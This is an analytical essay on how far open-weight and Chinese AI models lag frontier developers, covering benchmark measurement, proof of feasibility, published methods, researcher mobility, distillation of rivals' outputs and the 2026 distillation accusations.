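A bigger difference is between public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and private ones. In one 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, the best open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Developers can train on tasks similar to those in a public benchmark, and sometimes its questions end up in the training data by accident. Distillation may also make scores uneven if a follower copies a leader's skill at some tasks but not others.

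The choice of benchmarks can greatly change the measured gap, as the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, the model was about as good as closed models two months older. On CAISI's benchmarks, two of which were not public, it was eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its list in advance, so it did not choose the tests based on DeepSeek's results.

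Z.ai similarly placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. But on PortBench, a private benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, well below the 60% CAISI had recorded for the older Opus 4.6.

But private benchmarks can make the lag look longer than it is. To keep their questions secret, their operators often use outside companies to host Chinese models, and those companies sometimes set the models up badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own cloud servers and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores, so poor hosting is unlikely to explain CAISI's eight-month figure.

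Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, thinks that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than their American rivals, but still make strong models. Lambert says followers also keep up by buying training environments, simulated tasks where a model can practise, at a steep discount after American companies have paid large sums for them new. That works well for coding, where a great deal of material is public. Lambert expects followers to struggle more in accounting, law and healthcare, where the data is private, but there are few good benchmarks for such work. The lag there could be longer than any of the figures in the table.

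#### Which follower and which leader

CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while Epoch compares open-weight models with closed ones. In early 2026 this made little difference, because the best Chinese models were also the best open-weight models. In Epoch's May data, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max Preview scored 150.2. But the two categories can differ. On 3 December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, almost three months further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone assessing chip export controls therefore needs the Chinese lag, including closed Chinese models, while a defender worried about unmonitored use needs the lag of the best open-weight model from any country.

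The size of the gap depends at least as much on which leader is used for comparison. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July assessment, 19 points behind GPT-5.5, which anyone could pay to use, and 36 points behind the restricted Mythos Preview. Epoch says its figures may understate the true lag because it leaves out models with too few public benchmark results and because leading companies do not always release their best models.

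Release dates add another uncertainty, because a company may finish a model long before releasing it. If a closed developer spends three months on safety testing and an open-weight developer spends two weeks, the follower looks ten or eleven weeks closer than it is. Nobody outside the companies has a full set of completion dates, so these measurements describe the lag behind the public frontier or behind the few restricted models that outsiders have tested.

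### Whether the lag is shrinking

There is no clear sign that the gap in general capability is closing. Epoch's average lag rose from 3.5 months to four, but four is well within the first estimate's confidence interval, and Epoch calculated the two averages differently. The analysis of 17 benchmarks suggests a longer-term increase, with the lag shortest around DeepSeek-R1's release in January 2025 and then growing on both public and private benchmarks. In Raschka's release-day figures, by contrast, the lag fell from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But these figures cover only a handful of flagship models on one index, and Amazon's Ergo, released a month after Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a lag nearly three times as long.

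Whether the gap appears to be closing also depends on the choice of index. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) took the main Artificial Analysis index in June and extended the trend in the shrinking lag until it reached zero. When Dborin repeated the exercise on all 18 of the company's measures, the average lag barely changed from just under five months. Much of the apparent catch-up came from coding, where open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two. On most of the other measures, they had fallen somewhat further behind.

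Raschka published on the predicted day, using a different index from the same company. On that index, the best open-weight model was still three months behind.

According to Mozilla's figures, the length of task that open-weight models can complete has been doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. Extrapolating this way tends to give too early a date, because a follower that depends on spillovers slows down as it gets closer.

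*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, makes the strongest case that the lag is shrinking. It argues against drawing one trend through several years of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of its time. Instead, it divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools). In each era, a closed developer takes the lead with a breakthrough, then others work out how it was done and catch up. With each new era, open-weight models have taken half as long as in the previous one to match the era's first closed model.

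That result can be true even if the lag stays the same, because Cloutier and colleagues measure how long a follower takes to reach a fixed target, the first closed model of an era. By then the leaders have released better models, and if they now improve faster than they used to, they may still be just as many months ahead. Three eras also provide only two comparisons, which is not much evidence for a rule that catch-up time halves. However, the time taken to reach a fixed target is the right measure for a restriction on one dangerous capability, and if the pattern holds, followers will match the next breakthrough sooner than they matched the last one.

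Epoch's scores show how followers can improve rapidly without closing the gap. At the end of May 2025, the best open-weight model was an updated DeepSeek-R1, at 142.2 points, and the best closed model was OpenAI's o3, at 147.3. Eleven months later, Kimi K2.6 reached 151.6, more than four points above o3, but the best closed model had reached 157.7. The best open-weight score had risen by 9.4 points and the best closed score by 10.4, so the gap had grown from about five points to about six. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to almost eight points. According to Mozilla, the gap was back to five points by 1 September.

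In Gan's model, this looks like a gap fluctuating around its resting value, with followers and leaders advancing at similar average speeds. Such a lag does not protect any particular capability, because followers keep passing levels leaders reached a few months earlier.

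## Proof of feasibility, published methods and researchers who change employers

Gan's spillover rate, δ, combines everything a follower learns from a leader into one number. But knowledge gets out in several ways, and secrecy blocks some of them much better than others. *Optimum Contracts for Research Personnel, Research Employment, and the Establishment of 'Rival' Enterprises* quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who observed in 1962 that any productive use of information reveals part of it, and that people who change firms spread it too. An AI developer's rivals can see from its results that something is possible, read its published methods, or hire the people who did the work.

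### Proof of feasibility

A company that tries something new may spend heavily and then find that none of its ideas work. Once a leader demonstrates a result, its followers know that at least one approach works, even if they do not know which.

Suppose a follower has five ideas for making a model better at reasoning. Each takes four months and $20 million to test, and the follower tests them one at a time until one works. It thinks there is a 30% chance that one of the five is right, and has no reason to favour any of them. If one is right, the follower will find it after three tests on average, at a cost of $60 million. If none is, it will run all five tests and lose $100 million. The expected cost is

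0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 100 = $88 million

for a 30% chance of success. The project is worth starting only if success is worth at least 88/0.3, or about $293 million.

Now suppose a leader releases a model that reasons well but discloses nothing about how it works. If the follower concludes that one of its five ideas must be right, its expected cost drops to $60 million, and the project is worth starting if success is worth more than that. A company that values success at $200 million would therefore start the project only after the release. If the leader also accidentally reveals a detail that rules out three of the five ideas, the expected cost halves to $30 million.

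| What the follower knows | Expected number of tests | Expected cost | Value of success that justifies starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its own 30% guess | 4.4 | $88 million | $293 million |
| One of the five ideas works | 3 | $60 million | $60 million |
| One of two particular ideas works | 1.5 | $30 million | $30 million |

Proof of feasibility saves a follower time by giving it reason to start earlier and run its tests in parallel. It does not shorten the search itself, because a follower that runs one test at a time and succeeds needs three tests on average, or a year, whether or not it knew in advance that it would succeed. A company that is sure of success might run all five tests at once for $100 million and finish in four months, which would be reckless with a 30% chance of success.

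The follower also needs to think of the right idea and have the means to test it. A leader's success with a huge amount of compute does not prove that a follower can do the same with a tenth as much. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), mentions stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, where leads have lasted for decades although everyone knows the technology works. Those leads depend on factories, capital and manufacturing know-how, which a follower does not gain by seeing that the technology works.

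### The reasoning models that followed o1

Arbel and Tokson's main example of the feasibility effect in AI is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024 and disclosed little about it. The company said it had used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for good results) to teach the model to solve problems through a chain of thought, a series of written intermediate steps. Users could see the chain of thought's length but could not read it, according to *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024).

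Researchers had long speculated that letting a model compute for longer before answering would make it more capable. According to Arbel and Tokson, o1 showed that the approach could scale, and competitors then redirected their work towards a goal they knew was achievable.

An academic team began trying to replicate o1 on the day OpenAI released o1-preview, and had written up its first attempt by 8 October in *O1 Replication Journey* (2024). In November, DeepSeek released a preview of R1 that beat o1-preview on mathematics and tied with it on coding, according to *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding* (2024). Moonshot AI announced a mathematics model, K0-math, that reached 90% of o1-mini's score on one difficult benchmark and 83% on another in the company's own tests, according to KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid, but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder* (2024).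 DeepSeek released the full R1, with performance comparable to o1's, on 20 January 2025, just over four months after OpenAI's preview.

Followers knew that o1 worked, but OpenAI's silence about its methods led some of them to spend months on the wrong approach. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a roadmap for reproducing o1, started from OpenAI's statement about reinforcement learning but gave equal prominence to search, where a model explores possible lines of reasoning and picks among them. The *O1 Replication Journey* team built trees of reasoning steps. By the time R1 came out, the evidence from replications pointed strongly away from explicit search, according to Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025). o1 appeared to be simply a language model trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning.

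#### How much was already under way

Four months is very little time to build a reasoning model from nothing, but followers had earlier work to build on. *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* (2026) traces the ideas behind o1 and R1 back four years. *OpenR* (2024), an open-source attempt to reproduce o1's abilities, also acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning in language models was not new.

DeepSeek in particular had most of the ingredients. In February 2024 it published GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it used for R1. In June it published the attention method used in R1's base model, as Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* points out. The base model, DeepSeek-V3, came out in December and was useful without any reasoning training. The November preview used a smaller model, so DeepSeek had its training method working before V3 was public.

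Amodei gave another reason for the speed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). Companies were still spending so little on the reinforcement learning stage that raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Anyone with a strong base model could afford that, and Amodei thought that producing R1 from V3 had probably been very cheap. He expected this to change rapidly once companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on the stage. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter chip controls, but regardless of his interests, a breakthrough that is cheap to test spreads faster than one that requires a large cluster for a year.

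The gap between the release dates also leaves out part of the lag. Anson Ho, who wrote *Keeping up with the GPTs* for Epoch AI, thinks OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. Ho had also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement. If that is true, Anthropic must have already developed most of the method by then.

The announcement of o1 probably explains why so many companies turned to reasoning models at the same time better than it explains how they built them. It would have been much less useful to a lab with no relevant work in progress.

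### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

Ho's other example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind demonstrated it at a prediction contest, CASP14, in late 2020. Within about seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which came close. On the contest's proteins, it scored 80.3% on a measure of how well a predicted shape matches the real one, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. The team trained it for four weeks on 64 graphics chips, which Ho estimates took about half the computation DeepMind had used.

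Besides having proof that the problem could be solved, the academics knew in outline how AlphaFold 2 worked, including that it used attention (a technique for weighing which parts of the input matter to each other) and predicted the structure in a single trained system. They did not know the detailed architecture or the training methods, which DeepMind published on 15 July 2021, the day the RoseTTAFold paper came out. They were also experts from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which had been developing its Rosetta software for modelling proteins since the 1990s.

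RoseTTAFold's ten-point shortfall gives some indication of how much the missing details mattered, though its smaller amount of computation may account for part of the gap. Working from an announcement and an outline, an expert group got most of the way to DeepMind's result in seven months. A follower that wanted to close the gap could then read DeepMind's paper.

### Measuring the feasibility effect for GPT-3

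Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) is the only study that attempts to quantify the effect. Cottier examined GPT-3 and eight similar language models and consulted about 30 experts. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind finished a better model, Gopher, seven months later.

In *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022), Cottier concluded that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips they needed, but lacked the insight that large language models would be so useful and would improve so predictably with size. His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up both companies by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

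The interval is wide because DeepMind, too, had already started. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher there, told Cottier that colleagues had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". A researcher at another lab thought GPT-3 had led other developers to scale up language models about a year earlier than they otherwise would have. These are recollections, and Cottier could not tell whether the companies had reacted to inside knowledge, the published paper or the excitement that followed.

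Most of that excitement came after people started showing on Twitter what they could do with GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service. Cottier ranked publicity above sponsored compute and open-source tools as a factor that accelerated followers. Access through a monitored service protects a model's weights but lets thousands of customers publicize what the model can do.

### Published methods

A published method saves a follower from repeating the experiments that the leader ran to find it. Cottier's study gives an idea of how much this helps, because OpenAI described GPT-3's design in detail but withheld the weights and training code.

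The first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, released in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3 became public. Cottier estimates that OPT's final training run cost $1.7 million in compute, compared with $12 million for GPT-3's. Published knowledge explains only a little of this sevenfold fall. Meta used newer chips that could be up to six times as efficient, which would account for most of it.

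Cottier estimates that compute, including trials and failed runs, cost $6 million for Meta's project and $49 million for the other. Meta spent about $4 million of its total on work other than the final run, more than twice the cost of that run, even though it was copying a model whose design was public.

The study also estimates how much time particular disclosures saved, or would have saved, two of the followers, Meta and EleutherAI. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, set out to copy GPT-3 but produced only a smaller model, GPT-NeoX-20B.

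| Disclosure | Estimated effect | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI published its training settings | Saved EleutherAI 1 month | 0 to 3 months |
| Nobody had released suitable training code | Delayed EleutherAI by 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| Nobody had released suitable training code | Delayed Meta by 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Nobody had released a large enough dataset or the code to prepare one | Delayed EleutherAI by 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |

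The missing code delayed the collective about four times as long as it delayed Meta, which had more engineers to write its own. Secrecy about details therefore slows small followers much more than it slows a rival with the resources to build a frontier model.

These delays, even EleutherAI's, are short compared with the 23-month lag. Meta's project took 78 days from start to trained model, and the paper followed about four months later, so Meta must have begun roughly 16 months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Meta was not working on a copy for most of the lag, so secrecy about methods could not have slowed it during that time.

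Published general insights save followers more compute than published training settings. Cottier estimates that publishing every training setting of a model like GPT-3 saves a follower 8% of the compute. In a 2022 paper, DeepMind worked out a better balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data, which cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 by about two thirds.

Followers also help one another. The chip company Nvidia released Megatron-LM, a set of tools for training large models, in 2019 and extended it later, partly to make up for tools OpenAI had kept private. Meta, EleutherAI and at least two other developers of large models then built on it. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade. A leader that keeps its own code secret cannot stop others from writing and releasing a substitute.

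#### What labs disclosed after 2022

In 2022, Cottier was 70% confident that the three leading developers, then Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would publish less about their language models. OpenAI's brief description of o1 fits that forecast.

DeepSeek released R1's weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, and described the training in more detail than usual, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). It did not publish the training data. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reported that the company later put the model through peer review at a journal and told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

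DeepSeek published its recipe for R1, giving other developers what OpenAI had held back. The Decoder's *Deepseek-R1 triggers boom in reasoning-enabled language models* (2025) describes a flurry of replications in the following four months. Lambert, quoted in Willison (November 2025), wrote that many Chinese companies had needed only six months to roughly match the best open models, and that some had started building such models only after DeepSeek's success. These companies may have benefited both from the recipe and from R1's proof that a Chinese company with limited chips could build such a model.

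A single follower that publishes its methods can undo much of the advantage a leader gets from secrecy. OpenAI kept o1's method secret, but DeepSeek developed its own and published it, so later followers no longer needed OpenAI's.

The leading companies still have secrets worth keeping. Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly finds ways to get the same result with less compute. Many of these improvements are small, equivalent to having about 1.2 times as much compute, while a few are equivalent to having ten times as much. If their effects multiply, a follower that lacks ten of the small ones needs about six times as much compute as the leader for the same result. No release reveals all of these improvements, and a follower would have to find them one experiment at a time, but anyone who has worked at the leading company will already know many of them.

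### Researchers who change employers

Researchers also carry tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and documents do not fully convey. In AI, this includes knowing which promising ideas have failed, how to tell early that a training run is going wrong, and how to keep thousands of chips busy. Cottier found that a shortage of such expertise was the second biggest obstacle for developers of models like GPT-3, after a shortage of compute.

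A company can partly make up for a lack of compute with experienced researchers, and vice versa. In 2022, Cottier estimated that a developer with about $10 million for compute could copy GPT-3 with around four people who had two years of relevant experience between them, because its budget left room for mistakes. With only $2 million, it would have needed people and hardware of the kind found only in the top three to seven labs. By that reasoning, chip controls make experienced researchers more valuable to the restricted companies, which have the least compute to spare for failed runs.

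Anthropic shows how much knowledge a group of researchers can take with them when they leave an employer. While working at OpenAI, Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with more compute. They therefore knew how OpenAI trained models and why larger ones were worth the money without having to learn it from a paper. In April 2026, Anthropic led in cyber skills with a model that OpenAI had not yet matched publicly.

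Ho gives several reasons to think that researchers move towards the leaders at least as much as away from them. Early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Some people leave companies with a great deal of compute for companies with less, such as OpenAI for the French company Mistral AI, but others leave universities for the largest labs. This evidence is mostly about pay and preferences, and it does not show how many people move in each direction or what they know when they leave.

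One researcher's move can matter more than the overall flow of researchers. If a hundred researchers leave China for American labs and one returns with the details of an unreleased training method, China learns the method even though the United States gained far more researchers than it lost. High salaries help a leader keep most of its staff, but keeping the method secret would require every employee who knows it to stay.

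The law gives leaders only limited help. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law protects a company's confidential files and methods but not an employee's general skill and experience, and the two are hard to separate when what an employee knows is which experiments are not worth running.

Stricter rules on changing employers would not necessarily favour the leader, because it also hires from its rivals. *Scientific Labor Mobility, Market Value, and Knowledge Flows* (Dindaroğlu, 2014) found that in other industries the movement of technical staff has both raised and lowered the market value of nearby firms.

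### Whether shared knowledge favours followers

Ho extends this point from people to ideas. Companies with little compute can copy those with more, but companies with more compute can also copy those with less, especially when the follower publishes its models and methods. Arbel and Tokson report that Meta set up engineering "war rooms" to work out DeepSeek's techniques after R1 came out. Amodei expected American companies to adopt any of DeepSeek's efficiency methods they had not already discovered and use them in training runs costing billions of dollars. Some discoveries save more compute in larger training runs, so a company with more compute can gain more from the same paper.

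Replication is also slower and more expensive than it sounds. In Ho's hypothetical, a follower that knows exactly how to copy a new model on the day of its release still needs perhaps three months to train its own version, while the leader moves ahead. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests that copying doesn't give them all the answers.

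As a rough guide to the size of the effect, Ho cites an estimate from the economics of innovation that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%. Ho concludes that replicating innovations cannot make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

That conclusion concerns who can compete at the frontier and has less bearing on when a follower reaches a fixed level of capability. If DeepSeek's methods help OpenAI, OpenAI moves further ahead, but DeepSeek reaches the level OpenAI had last year no later than it otherwise would. The two-way flow therefore helps the leader stay ahead without giving defenders more time to prepare for a particular danger.

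The heavy spending on experiments is also ambiguous, because some of those experiments are the followers' own research and others are probably needed to copy the leader's work. Meta's project suggests that copying can require substantial experimentation even when the leader has published its design. This is another reason to expect chip controls to slow spillovers as well as followers' own research.

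### How fast other industries copy

AI has had few breakthroughs of this kind, so a larger sample has to come from older industries. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981), in *Imitation Costs and Patents*, collected data on 48 new products from American firms making chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. Competitors had already copied 34 of them, and the innovating firms estimated what it would take to copy the other 14 legally.

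On average, copying a product cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long. But for half the products, the imitator's cost was either below 40% of the innovator's or above 90%. For about one in seven, copying cost at least as much as the original development. Mansfield explains in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that this was often because the innovator had specialised know-how that its patents did not reveal.

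Patents gave only modest protection. They raised the cost of copying the patented products by a median of 11%, and competitors copied 60% of the successful ones within four years. Patenting two unpatented products would have made them cheaper to copy, because the firm would have had to disclose information it was keeping secret.

Meta's copy of GPT-3 cost an estimated $6 million, or 12% of the original's $49 million, a much smaller share than for these products. Better chips may explain much of the difference, since without them the copy might have cost up to $36 million, about 73% of the original. Cottier's figures are too uncertain to give the comparison much weight, and Mansfield's costs include factories and marketing, but it gives no reason to think that copying a large model is unusually cheap apart from the savings from better hardware.

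Mansfield and colleagues measured imitation time from the start of the imitator's own research, so the lag behind the innovator also depends on when that research starts. In 1985, Mansfield published data from 100 American firms showing that rivals generally knew within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop a new product or process. They knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

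An imitator that learns of a product during its development can remove most of the developer's lead before the product becomes public. Suppose a product takes three years to develop and an imitator needs 70% of that time, or about 25 months. If the imitator starts on launch day, it will finish 25 months behind. If it hears of the project 15 months in and starts at once, it will finish only four months behind. Mansfield did not combine the averages in this way, and many firms would wait to see whether the product sold before copying it.

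A leak that takes a year would come too late to affect an AI project lasting a few months, but AI labs may learn of each other's work sooner. Cottier notes that a journalist appears to have described OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, or early work on it, 11 months before the company announced it.

Firms have also become much quicker to enter one another's markets. In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) studied 46 major product innovations in the United States. The average time between the first commercial sale and the arrival of competitors fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for innovations from 1967 to 1986. Agarwal and Gort attribute most of the change to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, and some of it to the growth of markets.

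These intervals end when a competitor enters the market, which may be well before it makes an equally good product. Even so, 3.4 years is almost twice the 23 months between GPT-3 and Meta's copy, and nearly ten times the gap between o1-preview and R1. A forecaster who relied on the industrial averages would probably overestimate how long a restriction on AI would last.

### What secrecy can slow

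Secrecy can slow the spread of methods and tacit knowledge, though unevenly. A company can stop publishing, guard its code and pay people to stay. Withholding one item may delay a strong rival by only weeks, as with Meta and the missing training code, but a leader with many small secrets can make a follower repeat many experiments.

A leader cannot take back proof of feasibility. OpenAI could hide o1's chain of thought, but once it released the model, rivals knew that such a model was possible. To keep rivals in doubt, a developer has to hide the result itself. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, partly to delay wide access to powerful models. He thinks both delays probably slowed followers significantly, but he doesn't say by how much. Waiting is hard for a company that wants credit for the result. A senior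 member of OpenAI described the months before the GPT-3 paper as "white-knuckling", because a rival might have published first.

Hiding a result also keeps it from the people who need to prepare. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview but announced what it could do, so software companies and every rival lab learned that they had to hurry. Anthropic could have told only the organisations that received the model, but the news would have been hard to contain for long, because there were more than 50 of them and their engineers were about to fix thousands of flaws.

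## Training on a leader's outputs

Even if a company keeps its methods secret, rivals can acquire much of what its model has learned by training their own models on its answers. This technique, called distillation, is common in the industry. Companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, such as OpenAI's "mini" models. The dispute is about followers that distil a leader's model without permission.

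### How distillation works

The follower writes a large set of prompts covering the skills it wants, such as fixing bugs or using software tools. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers along with any reasoning it can see. It then filters the answers, for example by running the code and throwing out whatever fails, and trains its own model, the student, to produce the remaining answers when given the same prompts.

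*PassNet* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6's outputs to make open-weight models better at writing compiler passes, software that rearranges an AI model's calculations so that they run faster. Claude made two attempts at each of 4,476 tasks, and the researchers kept the 3,899 attempts that scored above a minimum. After training on those, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba improved its score from 0.139 to 0.371. Frontier models scored 0.410, so the training closed about 86% of the gap on this one task.

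#### Text and probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token it knows. Suppose the teacher has to finish the sentence "The patient probably has" and gives "flu" 60%, "pneumonia" 30% and "asthma" 10%. A student that trains on text sees only the word the teacher happened to write. If that was "flu", the student adjusts itself to reduce

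−log q(flu)

where q is the student's own probability. A student that trains on the teacher's probabilities reduces

−(0.6 log q(flu) + 0.3 log q(pneumonia) + 0.1 log q(asthma))

which is lowest when its probabilities match the teacher's. It learns from a single example that pneumonia is half as likely as flu. From text, it would need to see the teacher finish the sentence many times. "Distillation" originally meant training on probabilities, which is probably why Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls the word inaccurate for training on text.

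*DistillGuard* (2026) notes that customers of a commercial service normally get only the text. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) explains that services withhold probabilities and full reasoning because competitors could use them to replicate the model without paying to develop it. Carefully designed queries can even expose part of the model itself. In a 2024 experiment cited by *DistillGuard*, Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of some commercial language models this way.

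A leader's written reasoning can teach a student model far more than its final answers do. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on the outputs of three commercial models. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the student scored under 1% before training, 3% after training on questions and answers alone, and 52 to 55%, depending on the teacher, when the reasoning was included. The starting score is so low that the student was probably learning in part how to set out a solution. The reasoning helped less on MATH, a harder benchmark, where the student rose from 1% to 11% with questions and answers alone and to between 12% and 16% with the reasoning included.

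### How much compute it saves

In the best-known public example, DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller Qwen2.5 models. The table shows scores that Epoch AI compiled. AIME is a mathematics contest for school students, and GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token, and R1 has many more parameters in total than it has active.

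| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH, but it keeps little more than a third on AIME, and its GPQA score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could retain the same broad set of skills.

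Ho also estimated that without R1, the students would have needed several times as much pretraining to reach their GPQA scores and at least a hundred times as much to reach their MATH scores. Because these estimates were so far apart, he distrusted the larger one and looked for broader evidence. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet human voters preferred the full model only about 56% of the time. However, the mini models often do worse on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge.

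One of these cases gives a figure for data and the other for size, and neither converts neatly into compute. Ho's "weak" guess is that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs for broadly similar performance by a factor of several, but probably not by a factor of ten, which is roughly the compute gap between the leaders and Chinese and open-weight developers.

If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a tenfold shortage is equivalent to 20 months of growth, and a threefold saving makes up nine or ten of them. These are rough conversions, not forecasts, because compute is only one of the things that determine the lag. But a threefold saving could take many months off a lead without ending it.

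These savings also depend on earlier spending by others. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) recommends distillation to startups and universities that lack large clusters of chips, but these groups can skip most of the cost only because other companies have already trained both the teacher and the model that becomes the student.

There is much less evidence about the lag itself. The closest to a direct test is *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), which compares each developer's successive models across several categories of skill. If developers learned a great deal from their rivals' models, a stronger rival in some category should be followed by a stronger new model there, after allowing for how good the developer's previous model was. The study found no such effect. It estimated a change of −0.078 points for each point of rival strength, with a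 standard error of 0.116, so the 95% range runs from about −0.31 to 0.15. That range still allows for a modest benefit, and the study does not separate developers that distil from those that don't. The researchers also found that developers improve most where they are weakest, but they think this could be because everyone works towards the same tests and progress gets harder near the top.

### The accusations of 2026

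On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek, mostly aimed at coding, tool use and long multi-step tasks. It said it had traced the accounts through network addresses and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. OpenAI made similar complaints early in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

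The three campaigns differed greatly in size. Ho estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, while around 4 billion are enough to distil R1. He agrees with Lambert that 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model. If DeepSeek's exchanges were the same average length as MiniMax's, they would total little more than a billion tokens, which is too few to explain much of DeepSeek's progress unless the company had other sources.

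In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, warned in a memo that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. The State Department then asked its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. According to TechRadar, the Chinese embassy in Washington had already denied the accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights".

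#### Moonshot and Kimi K3

On 22 July, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Kratsios accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied on X that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked about training a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes the post and AI experts who called the accusation "political" and "reckless". *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026) reports that Chinese officials called the accusation unsubstantiated, but that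 Moonshot had made no formal statement about it by 24 July.

The day before Kratsios spoke, Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business for corporate customers, denied similar rumours that K3 copied existing models. He credited the company's own technical work, including a training method that he said gets the results of 40 trillion tokens from 20 trillion. Li (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, also reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3's open release, accepted that distillation could not account for its performance.

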